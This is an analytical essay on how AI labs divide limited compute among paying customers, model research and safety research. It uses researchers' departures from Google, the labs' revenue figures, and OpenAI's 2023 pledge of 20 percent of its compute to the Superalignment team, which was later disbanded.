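Noam Shazeer is the most famous of the three. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back, and he began co-leading Gemini. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, according to the October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan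 Times. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, he left for OpenAI, which put him in charge of research on model design, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

Others connect such cases to customers. Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg that a researcher with a "pie-in-the-sky project" who is "competing with a revenue-yielding customer" is in a tough position. Current and former employees said Google's researchers sometimes feel they are losing compute to paying customers. The Journal's unnamed sources said Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

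Google didn't respond to the individual complaints in any of the statements that news organizations quoted, including the one to Bloomberg about balancing customers against long-term research. When Shazeer left, the company thanked him for his contributions and wished him well. Pichai acknowledged that Google was short of compute "in the near term" and said it was investing to fix that.

### Who got the chips

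None of the three researchers says in these published accounts that a customer got the chips their project needed. In his note, Shazeer blamed another project. The Journal didn't identify that project, and if it was a product for customers, his case would support the view. The more natural reading is that one research project displaced another. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. Researchers can lose chips that way even if Google gains no customers.

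Ioannis Antonoglou also complained about priorities within research. He helped build Gemini at Google DeepMind and left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI with a colleague, Misha Laskin. He told Bloomberg that Google was spending too little compute on post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model after its main training run. He and Laskin believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was the next frontier, and they weren't sure Google would pursue it.

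Goldie's case is harder to classify. Google found more compute for her when it wanted to keep her, so a lack of chips can't fully explain its earlier decision. The published account doesn't identify who would have given up the chips.

Dai blamed the top labs' strategy. He said they have to build the best coding model because "no one wants to be second to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can perform on par with humans). He probably would not have got his chips even if Google had had fewer customers. Google ranks its projects, and any freed TPUs would probably have gone first to Gemini, which ranked above his project. His project would have benefited only once all the higher-ranked work had as much compute as it could use.

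Customers may still have affected his project indirectly. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google is focusing on models that write code, which competitors have shown can be popular and bring in revenue. So the prospect of sales may have shaped which research Google favored. Chips used to develop a coding model would count as research compute rather than serving compute, but a researcher who wants to study board games could still lose them. The Google cases support this indirect effect better than they support the claim OpenAI's executives made about the image launch.

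Google Cloud's customers compete directly with researchers for TPUs, but Google hasn't said how many more chips its researchers would get if it rented out fewer. That number can't be worked out from a few researchers' complaints, particularly because their projects also competed with others inside the lab.

### People who leave are not a fair sample

Departures are also a poor guide to how most researchers fare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are badly short of compute. If 20 percent of those 100 and 5 percent of the other 900 leave in a year, 65 people leave. Twenty of them, or 31 percent, were short of compute, compared with 10 percent of the whole lab. A reporter who talked only to people who had left would overestimate the share of researchers short of compute by a factor of about three.

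Bloomberg also spoke to current employees, which strengthens its account, but the detailed stories come from people who had left. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because researchers who are short of compute but stay have good reason not to complain to a journalist under their own names.

People also had other reasons to leave. Shazeer's departure was one of several at the major labs in June 2026, when competition for researchers was intensifying and many developers believed AGI was near, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In the public farewell quoted in Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, he praised his Google colleagues and didn't mention compute. This is weak evidence that compute wasn't his reason, since people seldom air grievances in a farewell, but he also moved to another company that says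 it is short of chips. The cut to his team shortly before he left may have pushed him out, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

Guesses about motives are easy to get wrong. In August, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left to start a company on the day Google announced Hassabis's change of role. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that outsiders saw the two moves as an indictment of Google's position in AI, while a Google spokesperson said they were unconnected.

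The founders who got compute elsewhere are a selected group too, because a researcher who left Google and couldn't raise the money for chips would be less likely to appear in an article about founders who had. Several former Google researchers told Bloomberg that they had better access to compute at their startups. Dai said that a startup knows what it will get if it pays for a year of compute, because "no one's going to take it away from you". But the Journal reported that cloud companies often want multiyear contracts and as much as 30 percent of the money in advance. Arcee, a startup that builds open models, lost a compute deal when its partner's data center ran late.

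## The view that customers pay for research and are rationed first

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that their researchers have so many chips because customers' money pays for the next year's compute, so research gains as the business grows. They also point to shortages in which the labs rationed customers' use through caps, delays or withdrawn products. The two claims are separate, because a lab could depend on revenue from customers and still take chips from researchers first in every shortage.

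### OpenAI's flywheel

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes OpenAI's business as a flywheel, meaning a process that feeds itself. Compute lets researchers build more capable models, which lead to better products. More people use those products, and the revenue pays for the next round of compute.

Friar supported the argument with three years of figures. She measured compute by the power it draws and gave annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The last column is calculated from the other two.

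| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | over $10 billion |

Friar concluded that compute determines how many customers OpenAI can serve, and said that more compute would have brought customers in faster. But the figures would look much the same if demand came first and OpenAI rented chips to keep up. The flywheel also depends on research compute raising revenue, and the figures can't show whether it does because they combine research compute with the compute used to serve customers.

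In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (August 2026), she wrote that growth pays for research, infrastructure and safety, but didn't say how much each gets. She also argued that when models become cheaper to run, customers find so many new uses for them that total use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. This complicates Rao's point that research into efficiency frees chips. If cheaper models attract enough new use, customers take up the freed chips, and researchers benefit only later, through higher revenue.

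Brockman has applied the same reasoning to competition between labs. According to Big Technology, he suggested in June 2026 that the lab with the most compute will win if the labs' models keep improving at about the same pace. A lab that falls behind in revenue would then have less compute for its next model and fall further behind.

### Rao's case for putting models first

Anthropic's minimum for model development is based on Rao's belief that better models bring in far more money, especially from businesses. In the interview that Sozai transcribed, he said each new model can do work the previous one couldn't, so customers bring it new tasks and buy more tokens. He said speed matters too, since an employee who finishes a week's assignment in a day can be worth seven times as much as an equally capable one who takes the full week. He credited better models, and the products built on them,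 with more than tripling Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026. He thought the effect was weaker among consumers, who seldom push a model to its limits.

Suppose a lab moves 1,000 chips from model development to serving for a month, and each earns $4 an hour, or about $2.9 million in total. If the move delays the next model by a week, and that model would add $50 million a month to profits, the delay costs about $11.7 million and the lab loses money overall. If the delay is only a day, it costs about $1.7 million and the lab makes money. (All these numbers are invented.) So high returns on better models don't by themselves justify rationing customers first. An executive also has to know how much the last 1,000 chips speed up model development, and Rao gave no estimate of that.

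One figure in Anthropic's S-1 supports him. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, model versions less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This probably overstates how much revenue depended on recent research, because some customers who switched to a new model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to be sending much of their work to cheap models while paying well for the best ones, which is roughly what must be true for Rao's argument to hold. But Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the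 differences between advanced models may narrow. Each new model would then earn less, though a lab that stopped developing them would still lose customers to its rivals.

### What the loop needs

Serving has to earn more than it costs, but that isn't enough, because customers have to cover the cost of the researchers' chips as well. Suppose each chip-hour costs the lab c dollars, whoever uses it. A share s of the fleet serves customers, and each chip-hour of serving brings in r dollars. The lab covers its compute bill if

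s × r ≥ c

If a chip-hour costs $2 and half the fleet serves customers, each hour of serving has to bring in at least $4. At $3 the lab makes a dollar on every hour it sells, yet it loses 50 cents per hour across the whole fleet. To pay for a fleet g times as large next year out of this year's revenue, it needs

s × r ≥ g × c

OpenAI's compute has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, each hour of serving in the example would have to bring in $12. These conditions leave out salaries and everything else a lab buys, so the real requirement is higher.

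Company accounts can make the loop look healthier than it is. Cost of revenue, which covers serving paying customers, leaves out the cost of developing the models. The newsletter OnlyCFO argues that this overstates the profitability of a company that must replace its main product every few months. If half of Anthropic's research and development spending were moved into cost of revenue, about 55.5 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026 would still be left after that cost (its gross margin). The newsletter calls the choice of half arbitrary, but the calculation suggests that Anthropic's customers were paying for a good deal of research.

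In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers covered all its operating expenses, including research. The company reported its first operating profit that quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. It made an operating loss again in the third quarter.

When revenue can't pay for the growth a lab wants, investors have to make up the difference. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for infrastructure, according to Big Technology. That is around six times the annualized revenue Friar gave for 2025, so investors were paying for a large part of OpenAI's next round of compute. They invested because they expected customers to pay later, which gives a lab another reason to keep its customer numbers rising, even when new customers don't yet cover their costs.

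More compute also doesn't always produce a better model. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that any training run may fail, and that a run can take months and cost many millions of dollars. A lab that can make several attempts can survive a failure, but one that puts most of its research compute into a single run may have nothing new to sell for a long time if that run fails.

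Finally, the chips have to arrive while customers still want them. Friar acknowledged that OpenAI commits to compute years in advance and that its capacity can exceed or fall short of use at times. She said OpenAI limits the risk by committing money in stages as it sees demand.

### The customers who waited

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in late February 2025, but among ChatGPT users only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got it at first. Altman wrote on X that he had wanted to release it to the $20 Plus plan at the same time, but OpenAI had run out of GPUs. He said the company would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then extend the model to Plus. Plus subscribers therefore waited about a week longer than Pro subscribers. Altman didn't say whether OpenAI had considered taking chips from research. A month later, during the image launch, OpenAI both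 capped customers' use and borrowed chips from researchers.

In August 2025, days after launching GPT-5, Altman published OpenAI's priorities for allocating compute over the next couple of months. Existing paying ChatGPT users came first, and he promised them more use than they had before GPT-5. API customers came second, up to the capacity OpenAI had already set aside or promised them. Improving the free version came third, and new demand came last. He expected OpenAI to roughly double its compute within five months.

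Subscribers pay a flat fee, so letting them use more earned OpenAI nothing extra that month, whereas API customers pay by the token. Altman was probably trying to stop subscribers from canceling. His list didn't include research, so it shows how OpenAI ranked its customers against one another but not whether researchers came before or after any of them.

The closing of Sora in 2026, which freed chips for coding and business customers, raises the same difficulty. OpenAI set April 26 as the last day for the video app and its website, and September for the API, according to The Decoder. The closure may still have kept the coding products from taking chips from OpenAI's researchers.

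Anthropic ran short of compute as Claude Code, its programming tool, became popular in 2025, and it limited free use and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. In late March 2026 the company also changed its session limits, which cap how much a subscriber can use the models in one stretch.

Even customers within their limits faced outages. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's API was available 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to April 8, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. Established cloud companies typically aim for 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. Software faults can also cause outages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the downtime more chips would have prevented.

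OpenAI has also used prices to limit demand. In early April it began charging businesses for Codex, its coding agent, by the token instead of by the message. Under flat or per-message pricing, a long agent task can cost the customer little or nothing extra, so people run tasks that are worth less to them than the chips are to the lab. Charging by the token leads some of them to stop, which saves chips as a usage cap would. Unlike a cap, it also brings in money for more compute from those who continue.

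### Whether research really comes before customers

Customers clearly bore part of the shortage at both labs, but that doesn't prove they went short before researchers did. Only Anthropic has described a rule that puts customers second, and it protects only the minimum compute for model development. The only public source for the rule is the company's own finance chief, Rao. In Sozai's transcript, he says Anthropic was short of compute for all its main uses and, if it suddenly got more chips, would probably divide them much as it divided the old ones. That sounds more like a shortage spread across the whole company than one that falls mainly on customers.

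According to Downing, Anthropic says in its S-1 that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. An opinion article in Observer cites a leaked draft in which Anthropic makes the same claim, describing compute rather than a lack of buyers as the limit on its business. A prospectus is stronger evidence than a podcast remark, but a company would also want to tell prospective shareholders that demand exceeds what it can supply.

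Whether demand exceeds supply depends partly on the price. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September, according to Yeni Şafak, which is odd for a company that can't serve all its customers. OpenAI had made much deeper cuts in July, and a newer Opus may have needed fewer chips per token, so Anthropic's cut doesn't disprove the statement in the S-1. But it suggests Anthropic was worried about losing customers as well as serving them.

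### A loop that can fail within a quarter

Anthropic had plenty of money during the shortage. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to S-1 figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It still had to rely on expensive short-term compute in the following quarter. Even a lab with ample revenue can't buy chips that haven't been built or that another company has already reserved.

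Anthropic aimed to double its capacity in 2027, two unnamed people told The Indian Express, but its annualized revenue had more than tripled in a single quarter. More efficient models can close some of the gap between capacity and demand. To close the rest, Anthropic has to cap usage, raise prices, or take chips from other companies or its own researchers.

Paying more does help a little. TeraWulf, which is building a data center for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for traveling electricians, although this made the project more expensive. Anthropic also began to consider sites as small as 50 megawatts, because developers can get them running sooner. These measures can save months, but they don't provide chips for customers who are getting error messages now.

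The flywheel could therefore describe OpenAI fairly over three years without being a good guide to any three months. Researchers may have more chips in 2027 because customers paid in 2026, but a researcher who lost chips in 2026 still had fewer to work with that year. If the loss delayed a model by a quarter, it also delayed the revenue from that model by a quarter.

### Research that follows the money

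Customers who pay for research also influence what researchers study. Rao said that customers tell Anthropic where a model gets stuck, and that these problems become targets for training. He added that Anthropic often tells customers to build their product anyway, because its researchers will improve the model in time. (It doesn't train on business customers' data, he said, and uses consumers' data only with their consent.)

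This helps a lab that struggles to judge which research is worth the chips, because a large customer's complaint is much easier to value than a researcher's hunch. It also favors questions that customers already know to ask, such as those about coding, which had many buyers, over work like Andrew Dai's on images of board games, which had no obvious buyer.

A growing research budget can hide this effect. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research, half of it on things customers have asked for. Revenue then rises, research compute doubles to 200 units, and the share used for customer requests grows to 80 percent. The compute left for all other research has fallen from 50 units to 40.

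Coding may be an exception, because a better coding model also helps researchers who work on other things. Rao said that Claude Code writes more than 90 percent of the code at Anthropic. If that speeds up experiments throughout the company, research on coding could make up for some of the compute it takes from other projects. It would help less where researchers are short of chips rather than programmers.

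### How far a lab can ration

An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that in a shortage Anthropic can limit use, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic has limited use and bought more expensive compute. If it limits use too tightly, its customers can switch to other providers.

Some customers have already moved because of outages or usage limits. David Hsu, the founder of the software platform Retool, told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but had switched to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down, as The Decoder reports. In 2025, startups including Lovable and Praxis AI grew frustrated with usage limits on Claude in Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and moved to Anthropic's own API, according to The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration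 over Anthropic usage limits*. Anthropic therefore kept them as customers. Amazon denied that a lack of capacity had caused the limits.

When a lab rations customers, it can lose far more sales from customers leaving than from the requests it turns away. Suppose a business spends $100,000 a month, and the lab turns away a tenth of its requests for one month, losing $10,000 in sales. If the poor service also raises the chance that the business leaves by five percentage points, and the business would otherwise have stayed for two more years, the lab loses another $120,000 in expected sales.

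When a customer leaves during a shortage, the lab's revenue may barely change. If other customers are waiting, one of them takes over the freed chips. The lab loses revenue later, once new capacity has arrived and no customers are waiting. Anthropic is especially exposed to this because it has committed to years of spending on compute, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

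By autumn 2026, big customers were looking at alternatives. Meta and Microsoft had been pushing staff toward tools they had built themselves, and daily use of Codex had grown tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Outages may have had little to do with either change, since many companies were also trying to spend less on AI. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and demand for its products may have been nearing saturation, according to Understanding AI. Understanding AI also estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend on compute. If too few customers remain when that compute arrives, Anthropic will have plenty for its researchers but much less money to pay for it.

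## The view that safety research comes last: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Some critics and former employees of the labs argue that safety researchers get compute last when chips run short. Customers can complain or leave, and researchers building the next model can point to the revenue it will bring, but safety researchers usually can't do either. In the best-known case, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of its compute to controlling AI much smarter than humans. Less than a year later it closed the team it had set up to lead the work, and people who knew the team said it had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI said it was keeping its promise. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the fifth or who would get it.

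### The promise of July 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The usual methods depend on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI predicted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that these methods would fail for systems much smarter than the people judging them. The company wanted to solve this problem within four years.

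The plan needed a lot of compute. OpenAI meant to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human researcher, then run it at enormous scale to work out how to align still smarter systems. The team would also use AI models to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, and would automate the search for bad behavior in models and its internal causes. It would train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its tests caught them. All of this requires training models or running them in bulk, so a team with few chips would have to test its ideas at a small scale.

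In the opening paragraph of its announcement, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20 percent would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main bet in basic research, but said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to deploying them.

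Journalists reported the promise differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, the pledge covered 20 percent of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post described it as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips OpenAI didn't have yet. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, wrote that the 20 percent would go to the Superalignment team. Leike also used a shorthand, tweeting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

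### Refused requests

The fullest account of what the team received is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on May 21. Kahn spoke to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions.

By their account, the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, any researcher could request "flex" compute, which meant GPUs for a new project beyond those already budgeted. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati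 responded to Kahn.

This matches the procedure Brockman described a year later, in which research leaders divide the research share among projects. The public pledge apparently didn't change that procedure. The team still had to compete for chips every quarter, and the pledge was one more argument it could use.

The argument wasn't very good, because nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so its leaders couldn't easily show that the company had fallen short in a given quarter. One of Kahn's sources said the pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent in each. It could even have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years, with most of the compute in the fourth.

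The team did release a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. But the same source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn's article doesn't describe those ideas or specify how many chips they needed, so outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI lost by refusing to provide the chips.

### After the board crisis

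In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever voted to fire him and told him the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never came back to work, although he formally remained at the company until May 2024.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that. They also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

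If the shortage of chips began with the November crisis, the team mainly lacked a senior advocate, and OpenAI could have fixed that by giving safety research another one. If it began in July 2023, an advocate alone would not have been enough, because the team was short of chips even while one of its leaders was the chief scientist, a co-founder and a board member. Both accounts could be true if the team had too little from the start and even less after November.

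Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Leike led the team and complained under his own name, so his posts are better evidence than any single anonymous account. They are also milder, because he qualified his complaint with "sometimes" and the passages Kahn quotes don't mention a percentage or the pledge. Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account.

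OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the Superalignment team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave a later date when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. May 2024 is the safer date because Kahn was writing within days of the event.

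Campbell told the jury that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. When OpenAI's side asked whether AI development needed massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. Her team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, which may not have required many chips. Her testimony supports Leike's account of the company's priorities, but adds little about how it divided its GPUs among teams.

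Altman and Brockman answered Leike on X, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put much more weight on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Another possible explanation for the refusals, then, is that OpenAI's leaders thought other safety work was a better use of chips. That doesn't explain why they had pledged such a large share of compute ten months earlier.

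### The 1 to 2 percent figure

According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI found that the Superalignment team got only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware.

Older chips provide less computing power. If OpenAI's oldest chips were a third as fast as the rest of its fleet, 2 percent of the chips would provide only about 0.7 percent of the computing power. Tech Brew doesn't specify whether the New Yorker's figure measures chips or computing power, so the shortfall from the pledge could be larger than the figure suggests.

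The investigation drew on memos that Sutskever had compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI years before it formed the team, so the notes he took there can't be the source of this figure. Tech Brew doesn't identify the source. The New Yorker's reporters and Kahn may have talked to some of the same people, which would make their accounts less independent than they look.

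Kahn's sources had good reason to stay anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take that equity back from former employees who criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The sources were close to a team that had just lost its leaders and its budget, so they may well have been angry, and some may have remembered the refusals better than the approvals. They all agree with each other and with Leike that the team was short of compute, but the exact percentage is much less certain.

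### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (US Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In the letter, OpenAI said that in July 2023 it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said it had meant the pledge from the start to cover "safety efforts happening across our company" rather than the work of a single team, and that it continued to uphold it. OpenAI didn't say how much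 compute it had used on safety so far. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI's answer was no, and it had answered yes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman had also publicly reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for safety measures. This wording omits that the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which makes the promise sound much larger than the one in Kwon's letter.

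The 2023 announcement supports part of OpenAI's reply. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, and in the second of its two sentences on compute it assigned the 20 percent to a problem rather than a team. But people understandably thought the compute was for the Superalignment team. In the opening paragraph, "this effort" comes right after OpenAI announces the team, and a company would normally give much of the resources for a problem to the group it calls its chief bet.

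The announcement doesn't support the claim that the pledge covered AI safety in general. OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. In the same text, it described making current models such as ChatGPT safer, and preventing misuse, bias and disinformation, as existing work to which the new team's research would be an addition. Chips that OpenAI used to stop ChatGPT from helping a scammer would count toward the 2024 version of the pledge but not toward the 2023 version. So OpenAI was right that it hadn't promised everything to one team, but it had also widened the purpose after the fact. (The senators made this easier by asking about AI safety instead of superintelligence.)

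OpenAI's reply also limits what Kahn's sources can prove, because they knew only what one team had received. If other teams were using a lot of compute to work on aligning superintelligence, OpenAI might have been on course to keep the 2023 promise even while the Superalignment team got less than it needed. OpenAI could have settled the matter by naming those teams and their share of the compute.

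### How much compute the promise covered

The phrase "secured to date" made the pledge much smaller than 20 percent of the compute OpenAI would use over the next four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, then used 100 units in the first year of the pledge, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's real compute also roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025.

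| Invented example, in units of compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything OpenAI uses | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, reserved for all four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
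| A fifth of each year's use | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

Alignment researchers get 20 units over four years if the pledge was for a fixed quantity of computing work, and 800, or forty times as much, if it was for a fifth of everything OpenAI used. The row with reserved chips falls in between and assumes that OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 machines and left them with the researchers. Those machines would do 20 units of work every year, but they would be a tiny part of the fleet by the end.

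OpenAI's wording fits the two smaller versions better, but someone who heard only that the company was giving a fifth of its compute to the problem would expect the 800 units.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could reasonably include chips a lab has ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had signed contracts by July 2023 for 1,000 of the 4,000 units it would use, a fifth of the secured compute would be 200 units instead of 20. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured, so outsiders can't work out how much it promised, even if they agree on the rest of the wording.

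The lack of a schedule also gave OpenAI a reason to wait. In the example, 20 units are a fifth of all the compute in the first year but only 0.7 percent in the fourth. Every quarter, an executive could tell the team that it would get its chips later, when they would be easier to spare, without breaking the four-year promise. But the researchers were trying to solve the problem in those same four years. They needed results from early experiments to decide which later ones to run, so chips arriving in the last year would have been much less useful.

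If the New Yorker's figure is right and the team got 1 to 2 percent of all the compute OpenAI used, it had 1 to 2 units in the first year, well below the 5 it would have had under an even schedule. But if OpenAI had kept the team at that share as its fleet grew, the team would have used 40 to 80 units over the four years, two to four times the 20 units in the smallest version of the pledge. OpenAI could therefore have met that version without giving the team more than 2 percent in any year. Instead it closed the team in the first year, and after that only work by other teams could count toward the pledge.

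OpenAI's statement that it is upholding the commitment is therefore fairly easy to believe but not very informative. Under the smallest version of the pledge, safety work across the whole company would have to average only half a percent of compute. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still be planning to do much of the work late.

The pledge is also easier to meet if OpenAI defines safety broadly, because more of its compute then counts. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reports.

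A recent change at OpenAI shows how much difference this could make. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused some frontier training and said new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute use. This figure is unrelated to the pledge's 20 percent. It means that a job that used to take 100 chip-hours takes about 120 with monitoring. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of the work in the fourth year of the example, or 270 units, the monitoring would use another 54 units, more than twice the 20 in the smallest version of the pledge.

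Monitoring probably counts as a "safety effort" under the 2024 letter. It fits the 2023 announcement less well, because catching a model that misbehaves today is different from finding out how to align a much smarter one. But the work OpenAI expected from its many teams included deploying new methods, so monitoring could arguably count there too.

The monitoring is also evidence against the claim that all safety work comes last. OpenAI was willing to devote substantial compute to safeguards on models it was already training or using, whereas the Superalignment team was asking for compute to prepare for models that didn't exist yet.

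### Why safety teams might lose the argument for chips

No customer pays for safety research directly. A lab can earn back some of the cost of making its current products safer, but customers have much less reason to pay extra this year for research on superintelligence. An executive who compares compute requests by expected revenue will tend to rank that research low, even if they aren't hostile to it.

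The results of safety research also come late, and a longer project has to pass more budget reviews. Suppose every project has a 90 percent chance of keeping its chips at each quarterly review, independent of the other reviews. A product improvement that takes one quarter has a 90 percent chance of getting through, while a three-year safety project has to pass twelve reviews and has only about a 28 percent chance. Most of the long projects would lose their chips even if no one decided that safety was unimportant.

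No lab has publicly described giving its safety team a defined vote on how compute is divided, so these teams may depend on a senior ally, as the Superalignment team did on Sutskever.

The first two reasons apply equally to other research with distant benefits. Andrew Dai wasn't working on safety when he concluded that Google wouldn't give him enough compute for his work on images. If OpenAI was refusing every team whose work wouldn't help the next model, then the Superalignment researchers lost out because their work was long-term. The remedy might then be to guarantee a minimum share of compute for all long-term research, not for safety in particular.

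But safety research is harder to move elsewhere. Dai founded a startup and attracted investors, who could hope to profit from a model that understands images. Research on aligning superintelligence offers investors less hope of profit. In February 2026, OpenAI said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI was giving the $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, and it stressed that outside work remained essential.

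Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million from the fund. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the largest grant would pay for roughly 48 Nvidia H100s for a year if the researchers spent all of it on chips. Some projects may also get access to computing resources. Outside researchers can test many ideas that labs neglect, but even with this support they can't repeat an experiment that needs thousands of chips or a lab's unreleased models.

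### What one team's experience can prove

The Superalignment case is good evidence that a safety team at OpenAI got far less compute than many people expected from the announcement, and that the public promise didn't protect the team's compute in the quarterly budget. OpenAI could have made the promise far easier to check by publishing the total amount of compute, the schedule and the teams that would receive it.

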